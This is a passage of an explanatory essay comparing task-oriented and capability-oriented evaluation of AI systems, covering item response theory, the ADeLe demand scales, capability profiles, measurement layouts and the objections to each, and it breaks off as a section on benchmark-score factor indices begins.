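# Measuring AI by capabilities or by tasks: two routes to a mature measurement science

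## What the two approaches measure

Developers test AI systems to see whether a new model beats the old one, companies test them before buying, and governments use test results to write and enforce rules. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in several of its key provisions. Evaluators disagree about what these tests should measure. Task-oriented evaluation reports how well a system performs a defined set of tasks. Capability-oriented evaluation uses performance as evidence about the system itself, to predict how it would do on other tasks, including ones that nobody has tried.

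Both approaches use items and benchmarks. An item is one question or problem in a test, such as a sum, a maze or a contract to summarise. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a rule for marking the answers and combining the marks into a score, most often the percentage of items the system gets right. A capability (some writers say "ability") is a property of a system that accounts for its success or failure across many tasks. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from scores, and statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. An item's demand level is how much of a given capability it requires, measured on a fixed scale. One item can require several capabilities at once. Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position* that a single question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may draw on factual recall, command of language and more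 than one kind of reasoning. A rise in the total score therefore doesn't show which of these has improved.

### The distinction of 2017

José Hernández-Orallo's *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* drew the distinction in the form that later writers cite. It went online in 2016 but is usually dated 2017, when it appeared in a journal volume. An earlier version, *AI Evaluation* (2014), which grew out of a summer-school lecture, traced the issue to two old definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky defined it more practically, as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers mostly followed Minsky, so they checked whether machines did the tasks well. Hernández-Orallo did not think this was a mistake, but it meant that a machine could pass every test without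 being intelligent in McCarthy's sense.

He wrote task-oriented performance as an average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every item μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of items that make up the task, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on item μ, for instance 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. E is the expected value, needed because a system may answer the same item differently on different runs. p(μ) is the probability of meeting item μ, which determines how much each item counts. An evaluator could instead report the minimum over M (the worst case) or the maximum. Hernández-Orallo remarks that researchers who choose the items for testing their own method can end up close to the maximum while reporting an average.

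For a specialised system, the job determines M and p. A pedestrian detector has to find pedestrians in street scenes, so a good sample of street scenes is a good test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes the same point for regulators, noting that task-specific systems have self-evident evaluation targets but general-purpose systems have no clear target. A general system is meant to solve problems it has never faced, so no list of tasks can fully cover its purpose. Hernández-Orallo concluded that specialised systems call for task-oriented evaluation and general ones for capability-oriented evaluation.

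He also worried that a task score can measure the programmers rather than the program. A program can do well on a small public benchmark through what he calls the "big switch", in which it recognises which problem it is facing and runs a solution that its programmers wrote for that problem. He suggests one could say that the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful machine, beat Garry Kasparov. The buyer of a single-purpose product has no reason to mind this, but it matters a great deal to anyone who takes the score as a sign of how the system will do on other tasks.

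However, it is too simple to match tasks with narrow systems and capabilities with general ones. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) object in *Just aware enough* that many specialised systems work in changing surroundings, among people and other machines, where doing even one job well requires more general abilities. Hernández-Orallo himself allowed for a gradual view, with classes of tasks ranging from specific to general. The choice of approach should probably depend on how much the conditions of use will vary, regardless of the system's breadth.

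### What an average leaves out

The value of Φ can depend heavily on the weights p. A system that solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on a test in which 80% of the items are easy. In a deployment where 80% of the items are hard, the same system succeeds 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of the time. The 78% is the true value of Φ for the test's mix of items, and a buyer whose own work has that mix can rely on it. But a rival system that solves 97.5% of the easy items and none of the hard ones would also score 78% on the test, and in the hard deployment it would succeed only 19.5% of the time, less than half as often as the first system.

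A task-oriented evaluator would draw the test items from the deployment so that the weights match. GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks taken from real occupations, applies this approach to professional work. A capability-oriented evaluator would keep the 90% and the 30% separate and reweight them for each new use. Reweighting takes little work, but it is reliable only if someone can sort new items into easy and hard before the system attempts them, and if the new items don't differ from the old in some other way that affects success.

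The condition is stricter for the plain average. Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Panel 6*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that aggregated performance is useful for a new task if that task comes from the same distribution and the operating conditions stay the same. He adds that this is almost never the case, but gives no count to support the claim. A firm that processes the same kind of invoice every month would have grounds to disagree, though the claim is hard to dispute for a chatbot that strangers can ask anything.

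In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), John Burden of Cambridge compares the two approaches using a system tested on a battery of mazes. Task-oriented evaluation, which he calls performance-oriented, reports the percentage of mazes the system solved. Capability-oriented evaluation reports a property of the system, such as the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Suppose that limit is 20 cells a side. If three quarters of the mazes in the battery are within the limit, the score is 75%. Adding enough larger mazes lowers the score to 50%, but the limit stays at 20. Burden's criterion for a capability measure is that its value should not change when the mix of difficulties does. A buyer can also compare the limit with the sizes of their own mazes. Two systems that both solve 99% of an easy battery may have very different limits, which their scores would not show.

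The contrast is much older than AI. In 1927 the psychologist Edward Thorndike, quoted by Hernández-Orallo (2017) in *From Tasks to Tests*, distinguished a test-taker's "altitude", the difficulty at which they reach a given success rate, from their "area", the share of all the tasks they get right.

A system's capability level is harder to establish, as Burden concedes. Mazes differ in wall layout and goal position as well as size, so a system might get lost in a small tangled maze but cross a large open one. The size of the largest maze it can solve would then be a poor description of its ability. Burden gives a similar example of a chess program that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. If a system's failures do not follow any order of difficulty that people can identify, there is no level to report. A capability-oriented evaluator therefore needs a tested account of what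 makes items hard for the system, and must show construct validity, meaning that the test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, Burden notes that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test designed for humans, partly because dogs cannot read.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) describes two ways evaluators have tried to measure AI capabilities. Some extract latent factors from the pattern of results on existing benchmarks. Others start from what psychology and cognitive science have established about the demands of a task. ADeLe, a set of scales for rating the demands of items, takes this second approach. Both approaches require the result on each item, not just a published total.

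### From a score to a level

In the maze example the system succeeds up to its limit and then fails. Real systems fade out gradually, and item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for testing people, describes the fading. Its basic formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's level, b is the difficulty of the item on the same scale, and a, the discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success changes around the point where level and difficulty are equal. At that point the chance is 50%. For multiple-choice items, modellers often add a floor for lucky guesses.

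If a is 1 in the earlier example, the system's 90% success rate on the easy items puts them about 2.2 units below its level, and its 30% success rate on the hard items puts them about 0.85 units above it. The formula then predicts that the system will solve about 66% of new items halfway between easy and hard, and about 5% of items two units harder than the hard ones. It also predicts that another system whose level is one unit higher should solve about 96% of the easy items and 54% of the hard ones. None of these predictions can be made from the average score of 78% alone. They depend on the assumption that one level per system and one difficulty per item are enough, which an evaluator can check by comparing the predictions with fresh results.

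The modeller usually estimates an item's difficulty, b, from the results of a population of test-takers, so an item counts as hard because few of them solve it. A new item therefore has no difficulty value until several systems have attempted it. A demand level, by contrast, is meant to be based on a property of the item itself, such as the size of a maze, so an evaluator could assign it in advance.

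A system's measured level also depends on the choice of model. Jo and Wilson note that two systems can answer the same share of items correctly and still come out at different levels under item response theory, when the items that one gets wrong discriminate more sharply than those the other gets wrong. They argue that averaging also rests on a model, in which every observed score is a true score plus random error and every item is equally informative. This is an objection to reading 78% as a measure of capability. It is a much weaker objection to an evaluator who claims only to have estimated Φ for a stated M and p, since a fair sample of items is enough for that. Both claims are open to their other objection, which is that models of human test-taking treat errors as random noise, whereas the errors of AI systems often follow systematically from the phrasing of the question, the sampling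 settings or the surrounding context. Adding more items in the same phrasing will not average out such an error.

### When a success counts as evidence

All this assumes that a correct answer is a sign of the capability in question, but it may not be. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a definition with this problem in mind. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the software around the model) in which, across the relevant queries, the model reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

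"Trying" here does not imply intention, and the authors propose a behavioural test for it. If a model is trying to do X, its output should change when the query changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Now suppose the prompt also contains an instruction to reply 57 to everything. The answer is still correct, but it no longer depends on the numbers, so it is not evidence that the model can add.

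The definition's reliability requirement excludes a program that emits random words and occasionally hits on the right ones. The clause about conditions allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with a better one, since its parameters are the same in both cases. The "trying" clause excludes success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin's examples include BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as word overlap. Its performance dropped on items that researchers built so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

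To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculates the success rate among the rest. This rate can differ greatly from a task score. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and succeeds on 57 of the other 60, its task performance is 57%, which is what a customer would experience, but it succeeds on 95% of its attempts. A government worried about misuse would want to know the second figure, because a different prompt might remove the refusals. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, the remaining outputs provide little evidence. A purely behavioural test also cannot distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions.

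They also allow for deployment-specific abilities, which an evaluator identifies by testing the model only on the queries and conditions of its actual use. A model that has memorised every answer it will need in a particular job can do that job without having the general capability. Deployment-specific ability is close to what task-oriented evaluators want to measure.

### Transfer, stability and decision relevance

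Burden argues that calling a system fit for purpose is already a prediction that it will perform acceptably on future instances of the task. Capability-oriented evaluators make their largest promise about transfer, which is how well a measurement predicts performance on tasks outside the test.

A scale is stable if a number on it means the same thing later, for newer systems and newer tests. AI has a poor record on stability. Hernández-Orallo describes a habit of "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which systems master a benchmark and researchers swap in a harder one. For example, CIFAR100 replaced CIFAR10 in image recognition, and SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in language. Comparing a score of 90% on the old test with 60% on its successor doesn't show whether systems got better.

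A result has decision relevance if a buyer, developer or government can tell from it what to do. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators tend to follow existing practice, which may not give decision-makers the information they need.

Temperature measurement does well on all three counts. A reading in one place predicts what will happen to other substances at that temperature, it keeps its meaning when the instrument changes, and a pharmacist can use it to decide whether to throw out a batch of vaccine. A science of AI measurement also needs all three, and meeting two does not guarantee the third. The firm with the monthly invoices can use a stable score to decide whether to keep the software without knowing how the system would handle contracts. A scale of maze size might predict results on new mazes for decades without helping a hospital choose a triage system. A formula that predicts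 how today's systems perform on new tasks well enough to guide purchases may stop working when the next generation of systems fails on different kinds of items.

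## The case for measuring capabilities, and how capability profiles are built

Hernández-Orallo and a group of colleagues, many of them at Cambridge and Valencia, have made the fullest case for capability-oriented evaluation. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People use general-purpose AI systems for tasks on which nobody has tested them.
2. A system's average score depends on the mix of items in the test as well as on the system, so it is a poor guide to any other mix.
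3. The demands of a piece of work belong to the work, and they change more slowly than AI models do.
4. When a system fails because an item demands more than the system has, people who know both quantities can anticipate the failure.
5. Evaluators should therefore measure a system's capabilities on the same scales as the demands of tasks, and compare the two.

Few people would dispute that AI systems will face tasks they weren't tested on. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that an organisation has limited time for testing before it deploys a system, so its tests cover only some of the tasks that will come up. Real work is also more varied than test material. A firm might test a system on writing to customers and on working out refunds, but not on a letter in which the refund depends on a customer's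 muddled account of what happened.

Burden's mazes illustrated the premise about averages, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give a real case. Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, solved 62% of about 3,800 items that mainly required knowledge of the natural sciences. The items included 699 at the highest level of difficulty. If someone added 500 copies of those 699 items to the test, the average would fall below 40%, although the model would be the same. Evaluators need not worry about this if they drew the test from the work the system will do, so the argument also depends on the claim about untested tasks.

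The claim that demands belong to the work is more original. Researchers usually estimate which jobs AI can do in one of two ways. Some ask experts, or language models in place of experts, whether current systems could carry out a listed task. Others look at what people already use AI for. Prunty and colleagues object that both methods describe one generation of systems and go out of date with the next release. If an evaluator asks what the work requires of whoever does it, the answer should last about as long as the work does. People who do the work can also supply that answer, since an experienced clerk can describe a clerk's job much better than the workings of a language model. The weak point is the assumption that a task requires the same things of a person and a machine. The requirements may differ, and if so they do not belong to the work alone.

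Prunty and colleagues illustrate the premise about anticipating failure with a high jumper, whose limit of two metres predicts failure at three, as the size limit did for the mazes. They conclude that a less capable system can be more useful if its failures follow a pattern. Suppose one system handles 80% of a firm's contracts correctly and fails only on contracts above a certain length, while another handles 90% correctly but its failures are scattered. With the first system, the firm can give the long contracts to a lawyer and use the system's work on the rest unchecked. With the second, the lawyer has to read every contract, or the firm has to accept that one in ten is wrong.

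This works only if failures follow identifiable demands. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is the largest attempt so far to test whether they do.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover what the researchers call elemental capabilities, including understanding text, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, working out what other people believe, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life.

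The remaining two scales, atypicality and volume, measure what makes an item harder without requiring more of any capability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A system may solve a familiar item from memory, and an evaluator who ignores this will overestimate its reasoning. Volume is the amount of work in the item, measured on a logarithmic scale by the time a competent person would need. A system that gets single additions right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, and an evaluator who took that 60% as a measure of arithmetic would underestimate it. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

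Each of the 18 scales has a rubric, a page of instructions that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) in ordinary language and gives three example items for each. To make a 4 on one scale comparable with a 4 on another, the researchers started with knowledge, where the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From figures on how many people reach each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l. That is nearly everyone at level 1, one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They then used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

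Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated the levels against people's actual results, and one of their own examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be a level 4 item for social cognition, although most children pass it by about age five. The levels may still put items in a sensible order within each scale, but people could find a level 4 item for chemistry much harder or easier than a level 4 item for social cognition.

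GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model, rated the items. For each item and each scale, the researchers gave it the rubric and the item, and told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items. People using the same rubrics took between half an hour and an hour to rate fifty items on a single scale, so at that speed they would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all the ratings.

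The items came from 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024, and covered 63 tasks, from chemistry and olympiad mathematics to law-school admission questions. The researchers started with 21,996 items and removed about 16% because GPT-4o had given them the lowest mark for answer-key accuracy, objectivity or clarity. They later removed about 12% of the rest because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

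To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers applied the rubrics to 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They measured agreement with an index where 0 is the agreement expected from random rating, 1 is perfect agreement, and values above 0.7 are conventionally considered good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. They then met to settle their larger differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 on knowledge of the applied sciences. However, some human raters lacked the expertise to judge the hardest items, and some could not explain afterwards why they had given a particular rating.

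### From ratings to a profile

The best test of how much natural science a model knows would use items that demand nothing else, but hardly any such items exist. Zhou and colleagues use a compromise they call the dominant slice. At each level of natural science, they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They keep an item with a 4 for natural science and a 3 for logic, at level 4, but drop one with a 2 for natural science and a 4 for logic, because a model that failed it would probably have failed on the logic. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

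They then calculate the share of items the model solved at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results, using the same form as item response theory. They call this the model's characteristic curve. The model's capability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B in natural science. Levels with at least 100 items all have the same weight in the fit, so adding copies of the hardest items would leave the 4.3 unchanged.

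Repeating this for every scale gives the model's capability profile, a set of 18 numbers calculated from that model's results alone. By contrast, adding new systems to the data can change the values for existing ones in ordinary item response theory and in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many systems' scores by a few latent variables.

The procedure has two weaknesses. First, an item rated 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves, so a model that is poor at logic will also appear somewhat worse at science. Second, the scales stop at 5, and the battery has few good items at that level, where the best models in the study still had success rates well above zero. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. They acknowledge that capabilities above 5 are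 therefore extrapolations.

Zhou and colleagues drew up profiles for 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, all released by early 2025. In general, the models succeeded less often as the demands rose, which must be true if profiles are to predict failure. Success fell steeply on the scale for attention and much more gradually on the scale for knowledge of the social sciences, where an item's level was least useful for telling successes from failures. Larger models mostly had more knowledge. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better in logic and mathematics, in picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, in social cognition. The finding on social cognition is shaky because, as Zhou and colleagues note in the preprint, only about 300 items in the battery bear on it.

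One of the 15, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, shows how a profile can explain scores that look inconsistent. Its levels were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. A typical item from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solved 90.5% of them. Items in the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark, demand about 4 and sometimes 5, and it solved only 13.3%. It also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA requires less reasoning. The ratings suggest this is because GPQA also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also use the profile to predict how changes in ability would affect scores. If the model's quantitative reasoning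 dropped from 4.5 to 3, it should do almost as well on GSM8K, but if it dropped to 1, it should do much worse.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

The same ratings allow a check on the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues use two criteria. A benchmark is sensitive to a capability if its items cover a range of demands for it, which they define as a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the mean level stays below 2 on every scale that it is not supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Six were not sensitive to anything. Among the other 14, what the makers said they were measuring and what the items varied in were often quite different, as a few examples show:

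| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | Scales to which it was sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences; knowledge of social sciences |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning; reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge; knowledge of social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation; finding patient data; arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
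| SAT (college admission) | Critical thinking; problem-solving; analytical skills | Atypicality |
| TempReason | Reasoning about events in time | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning; abstraction; attention; identifying relevant information |

OmniMath is the best of these because it covers a range of logical demands, but a model could also fail its items by losing track of the relevant details.

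The LSAT can require logic and still fail the sensitivity criterion, because a benchmark fails if all its items demand about the same level of logic, even a high one. Without easier and harder items, such a benchmark cannot show where a system's limit lies. It can still show whether a system copes with that one level, which may be all a law school wants to know. Specificity matters even less to an evaluator who cares about the task. A doctor who has to calculate a dose must first find the right figures in a long set of notes, so the scanning in MedCalcBench is part of the job. The finding counts against reading these scores as measurements of reasoning or of medical calculation in general, but not against using the benchmarks as samples of tasks. The researchers also chose the cut-offs of 2 and 1 themselves, and other cut-offs would give a somewhat different list.

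The diagnosis does help with a long-running dispute about how well language models reason. In 2022, some researchers announced that the models were capable of complex reasoning. Three years later, after the models had improved greatly, others said they could do only trivial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and found the same mixture of levels and extra demands. Two groups can therefore report honestly on "reasoning" and still disagree because their items are several levels apart.

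### Several demands at once

A capability profile does not show how demands combine. The small DeepSeek model was at 4.2 or above on the three scales that matter most for olympiad problems. For an item rated 4 on all three, any one of the model's curves would suggest a somewhat better than even chance of success, yet it solved only 13.3% of the hard set. Some of those items demanded a 5, which explains part of the gap. But if an item needs three capabilities together, and each is sufficient 55% of the time independently of the others, all three will be sufficient only about 17% of the time.

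*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a method for estimating several capabilities together. In its example, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world must fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and find its way there. If the agent fails, the evaluator cannot tell which of these abilities it lacked. But if the same agent handles equally difficult routes and equally heavy memory demands in other test items, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely cause. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation.

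They formalise this in a measurement layout, a diagram of how the features of an item and the properties of a system together lead to success or failure. At each point where they meet, a formula called the linking function combines them. The properties include capabilities, biases such as a tendency to turn left, and a level of noise for unexplained lapses. The linking function can multiply the chances of success when an item needs all of several capabilities, or add them when strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. Other formulas lie between these two.

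Burden and colleagues tested their method on results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in an arena. The results covered 68 agents on 69 tasks, and the researchers knew nothing about how the agents worked. Their layout had two capabilities, navigation and vision. For navigation, they took the agent's navigation level, adjusted it for any left or right bias, and subtracted the distance to the reward, plus a penalty if the reward was behind the agent. They then used an S-shaped curve to turn the result into a probability. For vision, they subtracted the smallness of the reward from the agent's visual level and converted the result in the same way. They multiplied the two probabilities because navigation doesn't help an agent that cannot see the reward. An agent with a 90% chance of reaching a reward at a certain distance and a 50% chance of seeing one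 of that size would succeed 45% of the time, apart from noise.

The layout predicts results from capabilities, so to measure an agent, the researchers ran the calculation backwards. They used Bayesian statistics to find the capability levels, biases and noise that made the agent's successes and failures most probable. The best agent solved 99% of the tasks and the worst 4%, and their profiles added little information beyond their scores. The profiles were more informative for the agents in between, some of which had similar scores but noticeably different combinations of navigation and vision capabilities.

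This is easy in the Animal-AI arena because distance and size have units, but there is no unit for how much planning a question about a train timetable demands. Prunty and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, rating the items with ADeLe-style rubrics and inferring the capabilities with a measurement layout. They also aimed to match the resulting profiles to jobs.

### The formulas, with an example

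Prunty and colleagues start from the margin, the amount by which a system's capability exceeds what an item demands:

m_k = c_k − D_k

Here c_k is the system's level on capability k and D_k is the item's demand on it, from 0 to 5. If an item makes no demand on a capability, that capability is left out of the calculation. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra level multiplies the underlying difficulty by the same factor, about 2.7 in their version. The margins on an item are combined into a single number z, which replaces a(θ − b) in the item response theory formula, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

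The important choice is how to get from several margins to one z. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, z is the average margin plus an intercept α, a constant that raises or lowers the chances on all items alike:

z = α + (1/K) Σ m_k, where K is the number of capabilities the item demands

If the weakest capability decides, z is α plus the smallest margin. The authors use a formula that covers these two cases and everything in between, called a soft minimum:

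z = α − (1/τ) ln[(1/K) Σ e^(−τ m_k)]

When τ is close to 0, this gives the average. As τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin.

Suppose a system has capabilities of 3 and 2, an item has demands of 2 and 3, and the intercept is zero. The margins are +1 and −1. If strengths compensate for weaknesses, the margins cancel out, so z is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. If the weakest capability determines the result, z is −1 and the chance is 27%. With τ at 1, the value the authors chose, z is about −0.43 and the chance is 39%. A second system with capabilities of 2 and 3 has margins of zero, so its chance of success is 50% under every rule. An evaluator who assumes that strengths compensate would therefore call the two systems equally suitable for the item, while one who thinks the weakest capability determines the result would strongly prefer the second.

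Prunty and colleagues chose τ using simulations rather than data from real systems. They simulated 20 artificial systems with known capabilities, generated results for them, and checked how well the method recovered those capabilities at different values of τ. With τ at 0, the correlation between true and recovered values was as low as 0.61 for one of the capabilities that nearly every item demands. With τ at 1, the lowest correlation for any capability was 0.76, higher than at any other value they tried. But they used the same formula to generate the results and to analyse them, so the exercise shows that the method works if tasks combine demands as the formula assumes. They say they have not tested whether real tasks do.

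The simulation also revealed a problem with the intercept, α. If every capability of a system goes up by 1 and α goes down by 1, all the predictions stay the same, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the results. When the researchers estimated a separate intercept for each simulated system, they recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92 with the true shape) but their overall height very poorly (0.12). Estimating one intercept for all the systems together raised the correlation for height to 0.98, and the researchers adopted this shared intercept. With it, a system's relative strengths and weaknesses come from its own results, but its overall level depends partly on which other systems are in the analysis. This gives up some of the independence from other systems that ADeLe presents as a main advantage of its method. A fixed convention for the intercept could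 restore that independence.

Prunty and colleagues applied the method to six systems from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 test items from 22 sources. The profiles had similar shapes. On average, the systems were strongest in semantic memory (factual knowledge, 5.6), followed by social cognition and language (both about 4), and weakest in object permanence (0.3) and reasoning about how to use objects (1.2). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level, and its biggest lead was in planning.

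The extreme values warrant some caution. The researchers initially assumed that each capability would probably be near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and both 5.6 and 0.3 are more than three standard deviations away. No item in the battery demanded as much as level 5 of any capability, so 5.6 is above every level tested. The raw results were also much closer together, at 59% correct on items that demanded semantic memory and 46% on those that demanded object permanence. The systems may really be this uneven, but the pooling rule may also exaggerate the contrast, because under that rule the weakest capability accounts for most failures and the stronger ones can be at almost any level above it.

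### A language model as the judge of difficulty

Proponents of capability profiles have themselves raised the main objections to them. One is that the method is circular. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the items, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. If it gave items high demand ratings because it could not solve them, the demand levels would only record GPT-4o's weaknesses, and similar models would be expected to fail on the same items.

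Prunty and colleagues reply that the two roles are separate, because a model that rates an item is applying a rubric that contains the judgement of human experts. Zhou and colleagues add that GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the settled human ratings (0.86). When they repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model from another company, agreement was almost as high (0.83), and even a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74.

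The human raters' agreement with GPT-4o is good evidence that it was following the rubrics. The evidence would be stronger if the five raters had not co-authored the study, because they already knew what its ratings were supposed to mean. GPT-4o's ratings also predicted its own results better than those of any of the other 14 models, but this is only weak evidence that the ratings were circular, reflecting GPT-4o's own failures. Two other predictors, which used only the text of the questions and no ratings, also predicted GPT-4o best. The researchers had also removed items on which the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, which probably made its record cleaner than the other models' records.

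Language models from different companies may still misjudge difficulty in the same way, because they learned from much the same text. Adding a third or fourth model as a rater would not help, but outside raters would, as would data on how many people actually solve the items at each level.

### Demands that occur together

Another objection is that nobody can measure 18 capabilities separately if items tend to demand them all at once. Prunty and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate every item on a different set of 18 capabilities from ADeLe's. The two models' ratings barely correlated on two scales, one for attention and inhibitory control and one for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), with rank correlations of 0.09 at most. The researchers dropped both scales. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from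 0.38 to 0.81.

They argue that the disagreements on these 16 were mostly small, because even on the less consistent scales the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on most scales most items in the battery are at level 1 or 2 (97% of them for language), and two raters who rarely use other levels will seldom differ by more than one. Raters can also score well on ADeLe's agreement index simply because most items deserve the same rating. Zhou and colleagues partly guarded against this by including at least three items at each level in the sample they checked.

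Prunty and colleagues merged the 16 scales they had kept into eight groups after finding that items demanding a lot of one capability usually demanded a lot of several others. The ADeLe scales overlapped less, with mostly low or moderate correlations and only two above 0.8, both involving abstraction.

Proponents answer that two capabilities are distinct if people could write many items that demand a lot of one and little of the other, however strongly the two demands correlate in existing benchmarks. The Sally–Anne test, for example, requires understanding what another person believes but no arithmetic, and a long sum requires the reverse. This seems right conceptually, and it is a good reason to keep scales that today's benchmarks cannot separate. But it does not help an evaluator who has only today's benchmarks, because if two demands always rise together, the results cannot show which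 capability a system lacks. For such an evaluator, reporting eight numbers, as Prunty and colleagues do, is more honest than reporting 18. The remedy, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, is to write purer items. But somebody would then have to design tests with particular capabilities in mind, and part of ADeLe's attraction was that it could reuse existing benchmarks.

### A list borrowed from human psychology

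Terms such as "metacognition", "social cognition" and "working memory" come from the study of people, and the abilities of AI systems may not divide up in the same way. Zhou and colleagues reply that their list is based on a taxonomy that also drew on research into animals and AI. They left out the structure psychologists have found in human populations, such as which abilities tend to go together. They argued in the preprint that some human constructs, including working memory, are not very informative about AI. But working memory is on Prunty and colleagues' list, and several people worked on both projects. The choice of capabilities is evidently still a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues call their list a catalogue rather than a taxonomy, and expect others to add to it.

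The levels raise a harder problem than the names, because a rubric describes how much an item demands of a person. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is very hard for a person to do mentally but trivial for a pocket calculator. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised routines, while AI systems, in their view, often succeed by statistical pattern matching. If they are right, the premise that demands are properties of the task needs qualifying, because some demands depend on how people do the task.

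The best defence of human-based scales is that they can be useful even if they are not the natural scales for machines. If a kind of system reliably fails more often as the rated demand rises, evaluators can use the ratings to anticipate its failures. The 15 models showed this pattern on most of ADeLe's scales, and the ratings also helped predict success on held-out tasks. But all 15 were language models trained on human writing and tested on text questions. People now often use models as agents, with tools, stored notes and other software that can supply what the model lacks. Prunty and colleagues mention a monitoring program that tracks objects in the background, which would in effect give a system object permanence, but their profiles describe models without such software. They conclude that the framework cannot itself show where human-based ratings go wrong for machines, and that evaluators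 will have to compare its predictions with what happens when organisations use the systems.

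## Capability indices computed from tables of benchmark scores

Drawing up a capability profile requires choosing the capabilities and writing a rubric for each. Other researchers skip both steps by starting with a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, and looking for a few latent variables that would account for the pattern. This takes much less work because published scores are enough, but the variables depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table.

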